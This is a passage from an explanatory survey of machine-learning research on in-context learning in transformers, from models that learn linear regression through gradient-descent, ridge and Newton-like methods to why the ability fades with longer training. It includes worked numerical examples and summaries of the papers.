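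However, burstiness may not have caused the improvement. Another model in the 2024 comparison, which could not attend from one document to another, reached 70.5% with a coefficient of 2.119. A model without this restriction reached only 65.0% when trained on sequences with the same coefficient. Related documents may therefore help mainly because they distract the model less. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) measures how often a pair of tokens recurs in a context and how reliably the second token follows the first, which is closer to the original idea of burstiness.

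## 2022 to 2025: small transformers that learn linear regression

In the experiments by Chan and colleagues and by Reddy, the correct label was often in the prompt, so a model could find and copy it. Linear regression means estimating a linear rule from examples, and the answer is a number that usually isn't in the prompt. Researchers can also compare the model's answers with those of several exact statistical methods.

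### The task

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers on prompts of this form:

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, ..., xₖ, yₖ, x_query

Each x was a list of 20 random numbers, and each y was w · x, where w was a hidden list of 20 coefficients, newly drawn for each prompt. During training, the model predicted each y from the matching x and all earlier (x, y) pairs, and the loss was the squared error. The main model had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and was trained on about 32 million different values of w.

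Garg and colleagues compared the model with least squares, which picks the coefficients w with the smallest total squared error on the examples. With 20 examples and no noise, least squares recovers w exactly. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. With fewer than 20 examples, no method can determine w, and the model also did about as well as least squares in that range.

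Memorised rules cannot explain this accuracy. Even the best of the 32 million rules from training would leave an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. A model trained on only 10,000 rules did almost as well as the main one, although the best of those rules would leave an error of about 0.5. Copying the answers of the nearest examples doesn't explain the accuracy either. When all the examples lay in one region of the input space and the query in another, the error after 40 examples was still only 0.004.

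The model's method was not fully general, though. The size of the inputs does not affect how well least squares works, but tripling them raised the model's error after 40 examples to 0.58. Tripling the coefficients instead raised it only to 0.028.

The method a model learned also depended on its training tasks. A model trained on linear rules with only three non-zero coefficients out of 20 beat least squares and nearly matched Lasso, which is designed for such rules. On small decision trees, a transformer's error after 100 examples was 0.12. XGBoost, a standard method for learning trees, had an error of 0.31 even when given only the signs of the inputs, which are all these trees use.

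### Gradient descent in one attention layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a specific method. Gradient descent improves a guess for w by moving it in the direction that lowers the error fastest. With N examples and step size η, the error and one step are

error(w) = (1 / 2N) × Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

new w = w − (η / N) × Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

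If w starts at zero, the first step gives (η / N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the query is

prediction = (η / N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

An attention head can calculate this sum if it leaves out the softmax, which makes it "linear attention". Such a head multiplies each value by its raw score, q · kᵢ, and adds up the results. Suppose each example is a single token holding both xᵢ and yᵢ, and the last token holds x_query and a zero. The construction then needs three things:

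1. The query and key matrices copy x and ignore y, so the score is xᵢ · x_query.
2. The value matrix copies y and ignores x.
3. The output matrix multiplies the result by η / N.

The head's output is now exactly the prediction after one step. The same identity made the foo and bar classifier a lookup without the softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues also handle a nonzero starting guess by having the values carry the current errors. Their layer also updates every example's y, so the next layer can take another step.

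For a worked case with one coefficient, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3. At w = 0 the gradient is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / 2 = −5. A step of size 0.4 moves w to 2, and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. Linear attention gets there without ever writing down w:

| Pair | Score (x × 3) | Value (0.2 × y) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Total | | | 6 |

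Softmax would turn the scores 3 and 6 into weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The weighted average of the two labels would be about 3.9, and without further scaling no such average could exceed 4. In the experiments, a single softmax head could not match gradient descent. Two softmax heads did much better because, after training, one largely cancelled the unwanted part of the other.

A construction shows only what a layer could do, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained a linear attention layer on linear rules with ten coefficients. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a single correction for scale, its weights also matched the construction, and a layer that averaged the two sets of weights performed equally well. The trained and constructed layers failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. The match in weights is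 much better evidence of gradient descent than the match in predictions, because the weights determine how the layer calculates its predictions.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a reason why training produces a model that takes one step of gradient descent. It proves that this step gives the lowest possible loss for a single layer of linear attention on this kind of linear regression data.

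Deeper linear models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Their behaviour fitted a variant called GD++, which also changes the inputs at each step:

new xᵢ = (I − γXXᵀ) xᵢ

The columns of X are the inputs of the examples, and I is the identity matrix. The change shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most, and gradient descent converges faster when the variation is more equal across directions. If XXᵀ has eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and γ is 0.1, the new eigenvalues are 1.44 and 0.81, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8. A five-layer model matched GD++ closely once each layer had its own step size and γ. But in these deeper models without repeated layers, the simple correction for scale no longer made the weights match the construction.

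In ordinary prompts, x and y are separate tokens. A two-layer model trained on such prompts matched one step of gradient descent, not two. Shortly before its loss fell to that of one step, the first layer's output at each token began to depend strongly on the next token. Von Oswald and colleagues interpret this as the first layer adding each y to the token for its x, which lets the second layer perform the gradient step, much as an induction head relies on a previous-token head. A language model can't attend to later tokens, so it would have to add each x to the token for its y instead.

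They concluded that trained transformers become mesa-optimisers on these tasks, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had seen no sign of mesa-optimisers in language models.

### Several methods, one answer

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the least-squares coefficient is Σxy / Σx² = 10 / 5 = 2, so least squares also predicts 6. The methods agree because the step size, 0.4, is the reciprocal of the average squared input, 2.5, so a single step lands exactly on the minimum. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature of the error, would take the same step. A model that answers 6 could be using any of these methods, and testing it on other queries would not reveal which, because they all give w = 2.

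Different examples can separate the methods. The pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6) follow the same rule, but their inputs are larger:

| Method, for the query 3 | After (1, 2) and (2, 4) | After (1, 2) and (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step of size 0.4 | 6 | 12 |
| Least squares | 6 | 6 |
| Ridge regression with λ = 1 | 5 | 5.45 |

Ridge regression, in the last row, adds a penalty λ on large coefficients, which here gives w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). However, a gradient step whose size adapted to the inputs would still be indistinguishable from least squares.

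### Ridge regression and faster methods

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared trained transformers with several textbook methods on linear rules with eight coefficients. When the examples had no noise, a 16-layer model's predictions closely matched those of least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many rules fit the data perfectly, and the model's predictions followed the rule with the smallest coefficients, which is by convention the least-squares solution.

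When they added noise to the labels, the model behaved like ridge regression:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here each row of X is one example's input and Y holds the labels. If the coefficients have variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², the best penalty is λ = σ² / τ². Ridge regression with this penalty also described the model best at every noise level tested. In this setting ridge regression is Bayesian inference, because the penalty corresponds to a prior belief that coefficients are probably small.

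The best-fitting method also depended on depth. A single gradient step was the closest match for one-layer models, though not a good one. Ridge regression was closest for models with two to four layers, and least squares for those with eight or more. The single-layer finding of von Oswald and colleagues is therefore compatible with deep models using a different method.

Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside the model. They trained small networks, called probes, to read XᵀY and the least-squares coefficients (10 and 2 in the worked example) from its internal vectors. The probes could read XᵀY from around layer 7 and the coefficients from around layer 12, the order in which a step-by-step calculation would produce them. However, both gradient descent and ridge regression use XᵀY, so finding it does not favour either. Probes also cannot show that the model uses the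 information they read.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used speed to tell methods apart. They compared a 12-layer transformer with an iterative version of Newton's method. With S = XᵀX, it repeatedly improves an estimate M of the inverse of S:

new M = 2M − M S M

w = M XᵀY

In the worked example S is 5, so M should reach 0.2. Starting from M = 0.1, the predictions for the query 3 approach 6 much faster than those of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2:

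| Stage | Newton's method | Gradient descent | Gradient steps needed to match Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.625 | 5.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.977 | 5.625 | 8 |
| 5 | 5.9999 | 5.8125 | 16 |

Gradient descent halves the error at every step, while Newton's method squares the relative error. Fu and colleagues trained a new readout for each layer of a transformer and found that the number of gradient descent steps that best matched the layer's predictions rose exponentially with depth. It would have risen linearly if each layer did a fixed number of steps. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer matched about three more iterations of Newton's method.

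The difference was larger when the inputs varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still matched about 21 iterations of Newton's method. The directions of high and low variation changed from prompt to prompt, so the model could not have learned one fixed correction for them during training.

Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run k iterations of Newton's method in k + 8 layers. The trained model cannot be using that construction, because 21 iterations would take 29 layers and the model had only 12. BFGS, another fast method, fitted the layers about as steadily as Newton's method did. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the transformer approximates *some* second-order method, meaning one that uses curvature. They also cite later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues in which a variant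 of gradient descent imitates Newton's method and matches its speed, which makes the distinction between gradient descent and second-order methods less clear.

There is strong evidence that deep models do not use plain gradient descent, which could not make that much progress in so few layers. The evidence for any particular alternative is weaker because it comes from comparing predictions. Fu and colleagues did not change the model's internal values to test whether it relied on an estimate such as M.

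### Whether language models do the same

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that none of these results shows what language models do. The regression models were trained on the same kind of task they were later tested on, always in the same format, whereas language models are trained on general text and their in-context learning is a by-product. Showing that *some* weights let a transformer perform gradient descent does not show that ordinary training produces them.

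Some of their objections concern the construction of von Oswald and colleagues:

- It contains the factor η / N, but nothing tells the model how many examples the prompt will have.
- Its key and query matrices consist almost entirely of zeros. In LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, they would have to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices are far from that.
- It requires specific weights, but the weights of GPT-J kept changing during a stretch of training in which its few-shot accuracy hardly moved.

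These objections are weaker than they look. Von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that their construction is not unique, because only certain products of the matrices have to match it. The individual matrices could therefore contain few zeros and change during training without changing the calculation. The factor 1 / N matters less with softmax, because softmax weights always sum to one and so already produce an average.

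A more serious problem is that language models are sensitive to the order of the examples, while gradient descent on the whole set at once gives the same result in any order. Gradient descent on one example at a time does depend on order, and the construction of Akyürek and colleagues works that way. Shen and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on eight news examples with two order-sensitive versions of gradient descent. The model's predictions changed with order much less after fine-tuning than when the same examples were in the prompt. This counts against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about whether the model runs a small regression calculation internally, because such a calculation could be more or less sensitive to order than fine-tuning all the weights.

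The main comparison used LLaMA-7B on four classification datasets, with one to eight examples given either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. Accuracy was mostly higher with the examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 36 to 49% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 65 to 75%. The ten most probable next tokens also differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the examples in the same prompt. But models fine-tuned with different settings also had little overlap with one another, so this measure would hardly count even two versions of gradient descent as equivalent.

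Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis may be too strong, since it covers every language model and every well-defined task. They also could not search every part of the model where gradient descent might occur, and tested only the value matrices of one middle and one deep layer. Their results make it unlikely that in-context learning is literally equivalent to fine-tuning, but they don't rule out that some heads in a language model do something like a gradient step on some tasks.

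### How many tasks a model has to see

Most of these experiments drew a new rule for every prompt. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when the training data contain only a limited number of rules. They drew M rules with eight coefficients each, where M is the task diversity. They then trained an eight-layer transformer on noisy examples of these rules and tested it on the same rules and on new ones.

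Two predictors serve as yardsticks. The best predictor for the training tasks is an average of the M known rules, weighted by how well each fits the examples:

weight of rule m ∝ exp(−Σ (yᵢ − wₘ · xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

The best predictor for new tasks is ridge regression, which treats every possible rule as a candidate. Both predictors are Bayesian, but they start from different prior beliefs. Suppose training used only the rules y = x and y = 4x, and the prompt is again (1, 2), (2, 4) and the query 3. The squared errors of these rules total 5 and 20. With the noise variance of 0.25 used in the experiments, the predictor limited to the training rules puts nearly all its weight on y = x and predicts 3. Ridge regression predicts 10 / 5.25 × 3, or about 5.7.

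With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the average of known rules, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by training on more prompts while keeping the number of tasks fixed. The extra prompts made the model less like ridge regression just below 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), but more like it from 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768) on. They expect the transition to become perfectly sharp as the number of prompts per task grows without limit.

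The threshold varied between models and with the number of coefficients. In a smaller model, it lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. In a larger one, it roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for eight coefficients to 2¹⁶ for 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of rules needed to cover the space of possible rules, which rises exponentially with the number of coefficients. Weight decay, a penalty on large model weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Later studies found comparable thresholds in models trained on Markov chains.

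Above the threshold, the model did not find the solution with the lowest training loss. The average of known rules would have scored better on the training data, and near the threshold the model saw each task about 4,000 times. Raventós and colleagues tested several explanations for why it used ridge regression anyway:

- The known rules might be so numerous that averaging them amounts to ridge regression. Near the threshold, however, that average was still much worse than the transformer on new tasks.
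- The model might store the rules only roughly. They blurred the known rules by the amount that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better.
- The model might simply need more training. Training the smaller model four times as long left its threshold in the same place, although this cannot rule out a change after even longer training.

They suspect that training favours some solutions over others, an effect called implicit regularisation. Part of the reason may be how much each solution has to store. Averaging over 32,768 rules requires storing about 262,000 coefficients, while ridge regression requires storing none. This would fit the finding that making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold.

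The result limits the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues. A model that did Bayesian inference over the tasks in its training data could not have handled the new tasks as well as this one did. The result is still consistent with Bayesian inference over a much broader set of tasks, but that leaves unexplained where the broader prior comes from.

Below the threshold, models often came close to ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it, which was an early example of in-context learning fading. The threshold is hard to apply to language models because nobody can count the tasks in web text.

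### Theory of when the ability appears

A full transformer is too complicated for exact predictions about training, so theorists often study linear attention instead. *Context Collapse* (2026) argues that linear attention can stand in for a full transformer because it suits regression and its training is similar in several respects. For example, the optimiser Adam works better than plain stochastic gradient descent for both.

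Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, reduced one layer of it to a form they could solve. With d coefficients per rule and ℓ examples, the main part of the prediction is

prediction ≈ x_query · G × (1 / ℓ) Σ yᵢxᵢ

G is a matrix learned in training. The average on the right estimates the input covariance multiplied by w, so the model predicts well if G approximates the inverse of that covariance. This amounts to one gradient step with a built-in correction for curvature. Since the correction stays fixed after training, the model should fail on inputs with a different covariance, and earlier work found that linear transformers do. The deep model of Fu and colleagues, by contrast, handled a new covariance in every prompt.

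They then calculated the error as d becomes very large. For the theory to give informative results, the other quantities have to grow with d at particular rates:

| Quantity | Growth |
|---|---|
| Examples in a prompt | In proportion to d |
| Different training tasks | In proportion to d |
| Training prompts | In proportion to d² |

The last rate makes sense because the reduced model has d × (d + 1) adjustable numbers, where d is the number of coefficients. That is 420 for the 20 coefficients Garg and colleagues used. As the number of training prompts grows, the error on new tasks can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent.

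The solved model tends to memorise the training tasks when task diversity is low and learns new tasks from the prompt when it is high, with a phase transition between the two. Lu, Letey and colleagues thus reproduced the main result of Raventós and colleagues in a model with no softmax and no MLPs. The required number of tasks grows in proportion to d in both, and their own experiments with full transformers showed the same scaling. The theory describes the solution that training reaches but not how the model changes during training.

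The ability to learn linear regression from a prompt often appears suddenly during training. Garg and colleagues usually started with easier prompts, using rules with five coefficients and adding one every 2,000 steps. When they skipped the easier prompts, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply, though with 50 coefficients it barely moved in 500,000 steps.

Linear attention offers a simple reason for such a plateau. Reduce the layer to two numbers: a, which scales the scores, and b, which scales the values. The prediction then depends only on their product, which plays the role of the step size. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so when both are small neither changes much. If they start out equal and r is their product as a share of its best value, training by very small steps follows

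rate of change of r ∝ r × (1 − r)

The remaining avoidable loss is proportional to (1 − r)². If a and b both start at 1% of their final values, r starts at 0.0001. If r reaches one half at time T, about 2% of the avoidable loss has gone by 0.5T and about 99.99% by 1.5T. Starting a and b ten times closer to zero makes the plateau about 50% longer but does not change how long the drop takes. The mechanism resembles Reddy's but involves no induction head. A model with only two numbers cannot explain why more coefficients make the plateau longer, or why easier prompts shorten it.

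## 2023 to 2025: why the ability can fade with more training

Regression models trained on few tasks came close to ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a similar reversal on the image-label task and called it transience. They reused Stephanie Chan and colleagues' 12-layer transformer and set of 1,600 characters. Every training sequence was bursty, so the model could answer each training question from either the context or memory.

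Stephanie Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context accuracy peaked, while Singh and colleagues continued for up to 50 million. When Singh and colleagues replaced the usual labels in a prompt with a random assignment of 0 and 1, accuracy peaked and then fell towards chance. Accuracy on characters missing from the prompt's examples slowly rose. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the decline. Repeated data cannot explain it, because the model saw at most 1.6 billion of roughly 2 × 10²⁷ possible sequences.

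In the earlier experiments, the ability had faded only when some sequences were non-bursty, which favours memorising. In the 2023 runs, looking up the label was enough for every sequence. It is therefore puzzling that the model gave up a method that worked, and that it learned this method first if it ended up memorising.

### What speeds up or slows down the decline

| Change | Peak of in-context accuracy | Decline afterwards |
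|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend; lower with 18 layers than with 12 | About as fast |
| Wider vectors | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings per character (10 to 20) | Higher | Faster |
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| Zipf exponent of 1 | Much later | Slower |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | In-context learning never appears | None |
| Word vectors from Llama models instead of pictures | Lower and earlier | Faster |

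The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. At moderate strengths it kept in-context learning from fading throughout the training runs, and in-weights learning (memorising) sometimes faded instead. Singh and colleagues concluded that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorising. But with penalties above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again and the model did not memorise either.

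Penalising only the weights in the MLPs or only those in the image encoder slowed the fading, but penalising only those in the attention layers did not. Earlier research had suggested that MLPs store memorised information, so this result suggested that memorising competes with using the context. In-context learning also lasted longer in wider models, which may be because there was less competition for space in the residual stream. This would fit the finding that extra width consistently helped on data that a model could only memorise, but not on data that it could only solve from context.

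The choice of test affects when fading seems to begin. In shorter runs with 12,800 characters, the usual test showed no decline, but a stricter test, in which two familiar characters swapped labels, already showed one. Architecture also matters. Kapl and colleagues compared a standard 12-layer model with a looped model and a model that gained layers during training. Over the same training period, both alternatives kept higher in-context accuracy and lower in-weights accuracy than the standard model.

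### A race between two parts

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, explain the outcome by how fast each strategy develops, as Reddy had before. Their one-layer transformer sees N labelled items, usually 100, and then has to label a copy of one of them as +1 or −1. They reduced it to an MLP that sees only the final item and an attention head that handles the context. The two contribute separately to the answer:

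probability of +1 = σ(z_MLP + z_context)

z_context = w × Σ aⱼ × labelⱼ, with aⱼ ∝ exp(β × xⱼ · x_query)

The function σ turns a score into a probability. The number β determines how strongly the head favours items that match the query, and w determines how much the label it finds counts. Early in training they change as follows:

rate of change of w = (c₁ / N) × (e^β − c₂w)

rate of change of β = (c₁ / N) × w × e^β

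Here c₁ is the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label. It starts at about one half and falls as the MLP memorises, which slows the growth of w and β. If the MLP finishes first, in-context learning never appears. Otherwise w and β reinforce each other and the ability appears suddenly, as in Reddy's earlier model. (The second constant, c₂, lies between 0 and 1 and also depends on the MLP.)

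The time needed to learn from context grows in proportion to N, while the time needed to memorise K items grew as about K^0.7 in separate experiments with MLPs. In-context learning should therefore develop before memorisation once K exceeds a threshold that grows as N^1.43. The measured exponent in trained transformers was 1.41. Near the threshold, most of about 250 runs from different random starts either learned from context fairly quickly or never did. The MLP could memorise all the datasets, so the outcome depended on speed rather than limited capacity.

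After in-context learning has appeared, the loss is roughly

loss ≈ c₃ × e^(−w) + λw² / 2

where c₃ measures how much the MLP still has to memorise and λ is the penalty on w. A large w makes memorising very slow but does not stop it. As c₃ shrinks, a large w is no longer worth its penalty, and the best value satisfies w × e^w = c₃ / λ. With λ = 0.001, this value falls from 5.2 when c₃ is 1 to 1.7 when c₃ is 0.01 and to 0.09 when it is 0.0001. By then the model hardly uses the context.

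Without a penalty, w keeps growing and in-context learning does not fade. To reproduce fading, Nguyen and Reddy had to penalise the attention head more heavily than the MLP. This agrees with the 2023 finding that penalising the MLPs preserves in-context learning, but not with the 2023 result in which the ability faded without any penalty. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that the effects of one overall penalty on different parts of a larger model are hard to separate, but this does not explain why the ability faded in the runs without a penalty.

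### A choice between two predictors

Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, start from accuracy instead of speed. Their simplified model mixes two predictors:

prediction = α × g(query) + (1 − α) × h(context, query)

The predictor g stores a separate answer for each query, while h averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. The gate α can differ for every input. Common gradient-based training methods can provably learn to set α to favour whichever predictor has the lower loss.

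The loss of g approaches its minimum as the model sees a query more often. With C possible labels and n sightings, the avoidable part is roughly

(C − 1) / 2 × ln(n) / n

The loss of h cannot fall below a certain level if some labels in the context are irrelevant, because softmax always gives them some weight. With ten labels, eight examples of which three are relevant, and the sharpness of attention limited as in the paper's own illustration, the loss of h is at least 0.19 nats. If the true labels are almost free of noise, the loss of g drops below that after about 120 sightings. In-context learning should therefore last longest for rare classes and for items that are hard to memorise.

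Experiments with small transformers mostly agreed. In-context learning faded sooner for common classes than for rare ones, and it never faded with very noisy items. A GRU behaved similarly, so the pattern does not require attention. The exception came when Bryan Chan and colleagues added a lot of noise to the handwritten characters. A model trained to memorise never did better than one trained to use the context, yet the ordinary transformer still lost its in-context learning.

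They also trained models on sequences that always contained a matching example, as in the 2023 experiments. On the handwritten characters, the ability declined after a few million steps but never disappeared. On artificial vectors it did not fade at all, so fading is not inevitable. Each artificial sequence had only one example, which was always relevant, so h had no irrelevant labels to average in. Singh and colleagues had suspected something similar. They thought that attention never matches the right example perfectly, so memorising may do slightly better even when both strategies give the right answers.

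### A hybrid strategy takes over

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, that a model can still use the context after in-context learning fades. The explanations so far assume that it ends up ignoring the context. They reproduced the fading in a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two labelled pictures and a third for the model to label. The pictures came from a set of 12,800 characters, with 20 drawings of each.

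Suppose that X always has the label 24 in training and Y always has 25. Four tests then separate the strategies:

| Context | Query | In-context learning | Hybrid strategy | Pure memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 | Guesses | 24 |
| X 25, Y 24 | X | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| A 24, B 7 | X | Guesses | 24 | 24 |
| A 3, B 7 | X | Guesses | Guesses | 24 |

The hybrid strategy uses memory to decide which of the labels in the context belongs to the query, even if that label is paired with the wrong picture. Singh and colleagues call it context-constrained in-weights learning. By the end of training, the model chose the right label 98.7% of the time on prompts like the third row, with only the two labels in the context counted as possible answers. When the correct label was missing from the context, as in the fourth row, it was right 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% for guessing among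 all 12,800 labels. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the balance shifted towards the hybrid.

The two strategies differ in the first layer but use the second in nearly the same way. In both, the second layer's heads attend from the query to a label and copy that label to the output.

- For in-context learning, first-layer heads at each label attend to the picture before it, as previous-token heads do in an induction circuit.
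- For the hybrid strategy, first-layer heads at each label attend to the label itself. The second layer then finds the label that training has paired with the query.

To test this, Singh and colleagues combined layers from different times in training. When they replaced each checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training, the behaviour of checkpoints after the initial plateau hardly changed. When they instead fixed the first layer at its state at a given point in training, the model's behaviour stayed as it was at that point, even though the second layer continued to develop. The switch from one strategy to the other therefore happens almost entirely in the first layer.

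### How the strategies help and compete

The shared second layer helps explain why in-context learning appears. When the labels changed from sequence to sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, training from scratch got stuck on a long plateau. A new model learned quickly when given the second layer and output weights of a model that had ended training with the hybrid strategy. In-context learning was easier to acquire when the model had earlier been able to solve the task another way.

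That second layer could have been left over from earlier in-context learning, so the team also trained a model on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Its second layer helped a new model learn from context when taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences, but not when taken earlier or later. Presumably the early layers had not developed enough and the late ones had become too specialised.

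The strategies compete because a first-layer head cannot give its full attention to both the label and the picture before it. When the team switched the hybrid-only model to ordinary bursty data early, in-context learning appeared and then faded, but it did not appear when they switched late. The hybrid strategy does not itself depend on in-context learning, since it developed much as before when they stopped the first layer from attending to previous tokens.

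They summarised these relationships in a small mathematical model:

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + κ‖a‖²‖d‖²

E₁ = ‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖²

E₂ = ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖²

The letters a, b, c and d are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and the starred versions are their target values. A product such as abc contains every combination of one number from each list. E₁ is the error of in-context learning, and E₂ is the error of the hybrid strategy. Both strategies need b and c, which represent the second layer they share. The last term, with strength κ, discourages keeping both a and d, which represent the two uses of the first layer.

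The hybrid strategy takes longer to learn because the list d has 160 numbers, while each of the other lists has 20. If μ is above zero, even perfect in-context learning leaves some loss. In simulations, in-context learning faded in that case, but when μ was zero it appeared first and stayed.

### A change in the data that makes the ability last

The role of μ suggested that in-context learning might not fade if it were as accurate as the hybrid strategy. In the usual data, the query and its matching example are different drawings of the same character, so the match is imperfect. Singh and colleagues used the same drawing for both within each sequence. Each character still had 20 drawings across the training data, so memorising was no easier.

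With this change, in-context learning appeared and lasted in the two-layer model. It also showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer set-up from 2023, which has MLPs. The larger model's runs were too short for the ability to disappear completely even with the usual data, but the results clearly differed between the two versions of the data. This is good evidence that imperfect matching makes the ability fade, because the explanation had predicted the effect of changing the data.

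The full explanation based on shared parts is less certain for larger models. A two-layer model with MLPs behaved similarly on the main dataset, but with only five drawings per character, its in-context learning faded and then came back. The team therefore limited the detailed analysis to models without MLPs.

The idea that memorising and in-context learning share parts also conflicts with Nguyen and Reddy's account, in which the parts are independent and memorising can only slow in-context learning down. Differences in model design may explain part of the disagreement. An MLP can memorise labels without attention, whereas the two-layer model without MLPs has to use the same attention heads for both strategies.

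### Fading without copying

Explanations based on copying labels cannot cover every case, because fading also occurs in linear regression, where the answer usually isn't in the prompt. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models on different numbers of linear rules. With 16 to 128 rules, the error on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the models came to rely on the rules they were trained on. With very few rules, the models came to rely on those rules without first approaching ridge regression. With 362 or more, they stayed close to ridge regression until training ended.

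Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In a Bayesian analysis of neural networks, the preferred solution after n examples has the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ × ln(n)

Here λ, the local learning coefficient, is roughly the number of weights that a solution effectively uses. Ridge regression is simpler than averaging many memorised rules but slightly less accurate on the training data. The more complex solution becomes preferable once

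ln(n) / n < (reduction in loss) / (increase in λ)

If memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises λ by 10, the switch comes after about 9,100 examples. If it lowers the loss by only 0.001 for the same rise in λ, the switch comes after about 117,000. More rules make memorising more complex and reduce its advantage, which would delay the switch.

The measured complexity of the memorising models rose with the number of rules and overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where fading began. Above 32 rules, it unexpectedly stopped rising. Ordinary training is also not Bayesian inference. The theory implies that memorisation should always replace ridge regression eventually, and Carroll and colleagues could not explain why this never happened in models trained on many rules.

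Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, also attribute fading to simplicity, but their explanation doesn't involve circuits. They studied kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between prompts and cannot form new internal parts. As the number of training prompts grew, it first learned the average rule, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the memorised rules. The general solution was roughly a simplified version of the memorised one. It mainly needs terms that multiply three numbers from the prompt, like those in one step of gradient descent, Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_query).

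In this account, a model generalises because it has not finished memorising. Fading therefore does not require competition between circuits, though competition may still cause it in transformers. The comparison with kernel regression is indirect, because kernel regression changes with the amount of data rather than with how long one network is trained. Turnbull and Simon provide more direct support from transformers. They substantially delayed memorisation by removing statistical patterns beyond the mean and covariance from the training rules, while keeping the number of rules the same.

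### Fading in language models

In 2023 Singh and colleagues noted that nobody had yet documented fading in large language models. They suggested that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of natural text delay it. But they were concerned about small models that developers train for unusually long to make them cheaper to run.

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, found fading during pretraining, but of a narrower ability. They tested whether a model can use the structure of a prompt when one of its tokens has a random vector that the model has never seen, which they call structural in-context learning. In one test, the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights had to complete an argument of this form:

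```
All X are Y.
All Y are Z.
Therefore, all X are
```

When X had a random vector, accuracy rose early in training and then fell below chance. With ordinary letters, accuracy kept improving until it was nearly perfect. MultiBERTs, a family of models trained to fill in missing words, showed a similar pattern. Early in training, a simple classifier could use their internal vectors to identify whether an unknown word in "The ... is ..." was a noun or an adjective, but by the end it did no better than chance.

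In Pythia, the ability to copy sequences of familiar tokens persisted, and translation from examples improved until late in training, so these results do not show that language models lose in-context learning in general. The narrower loss more likely occurs because trained token vectors become very different from random ones. Anand and colleagues found that, in a small model, the ability disappeared just as the token vectors began to encode parts of speech.

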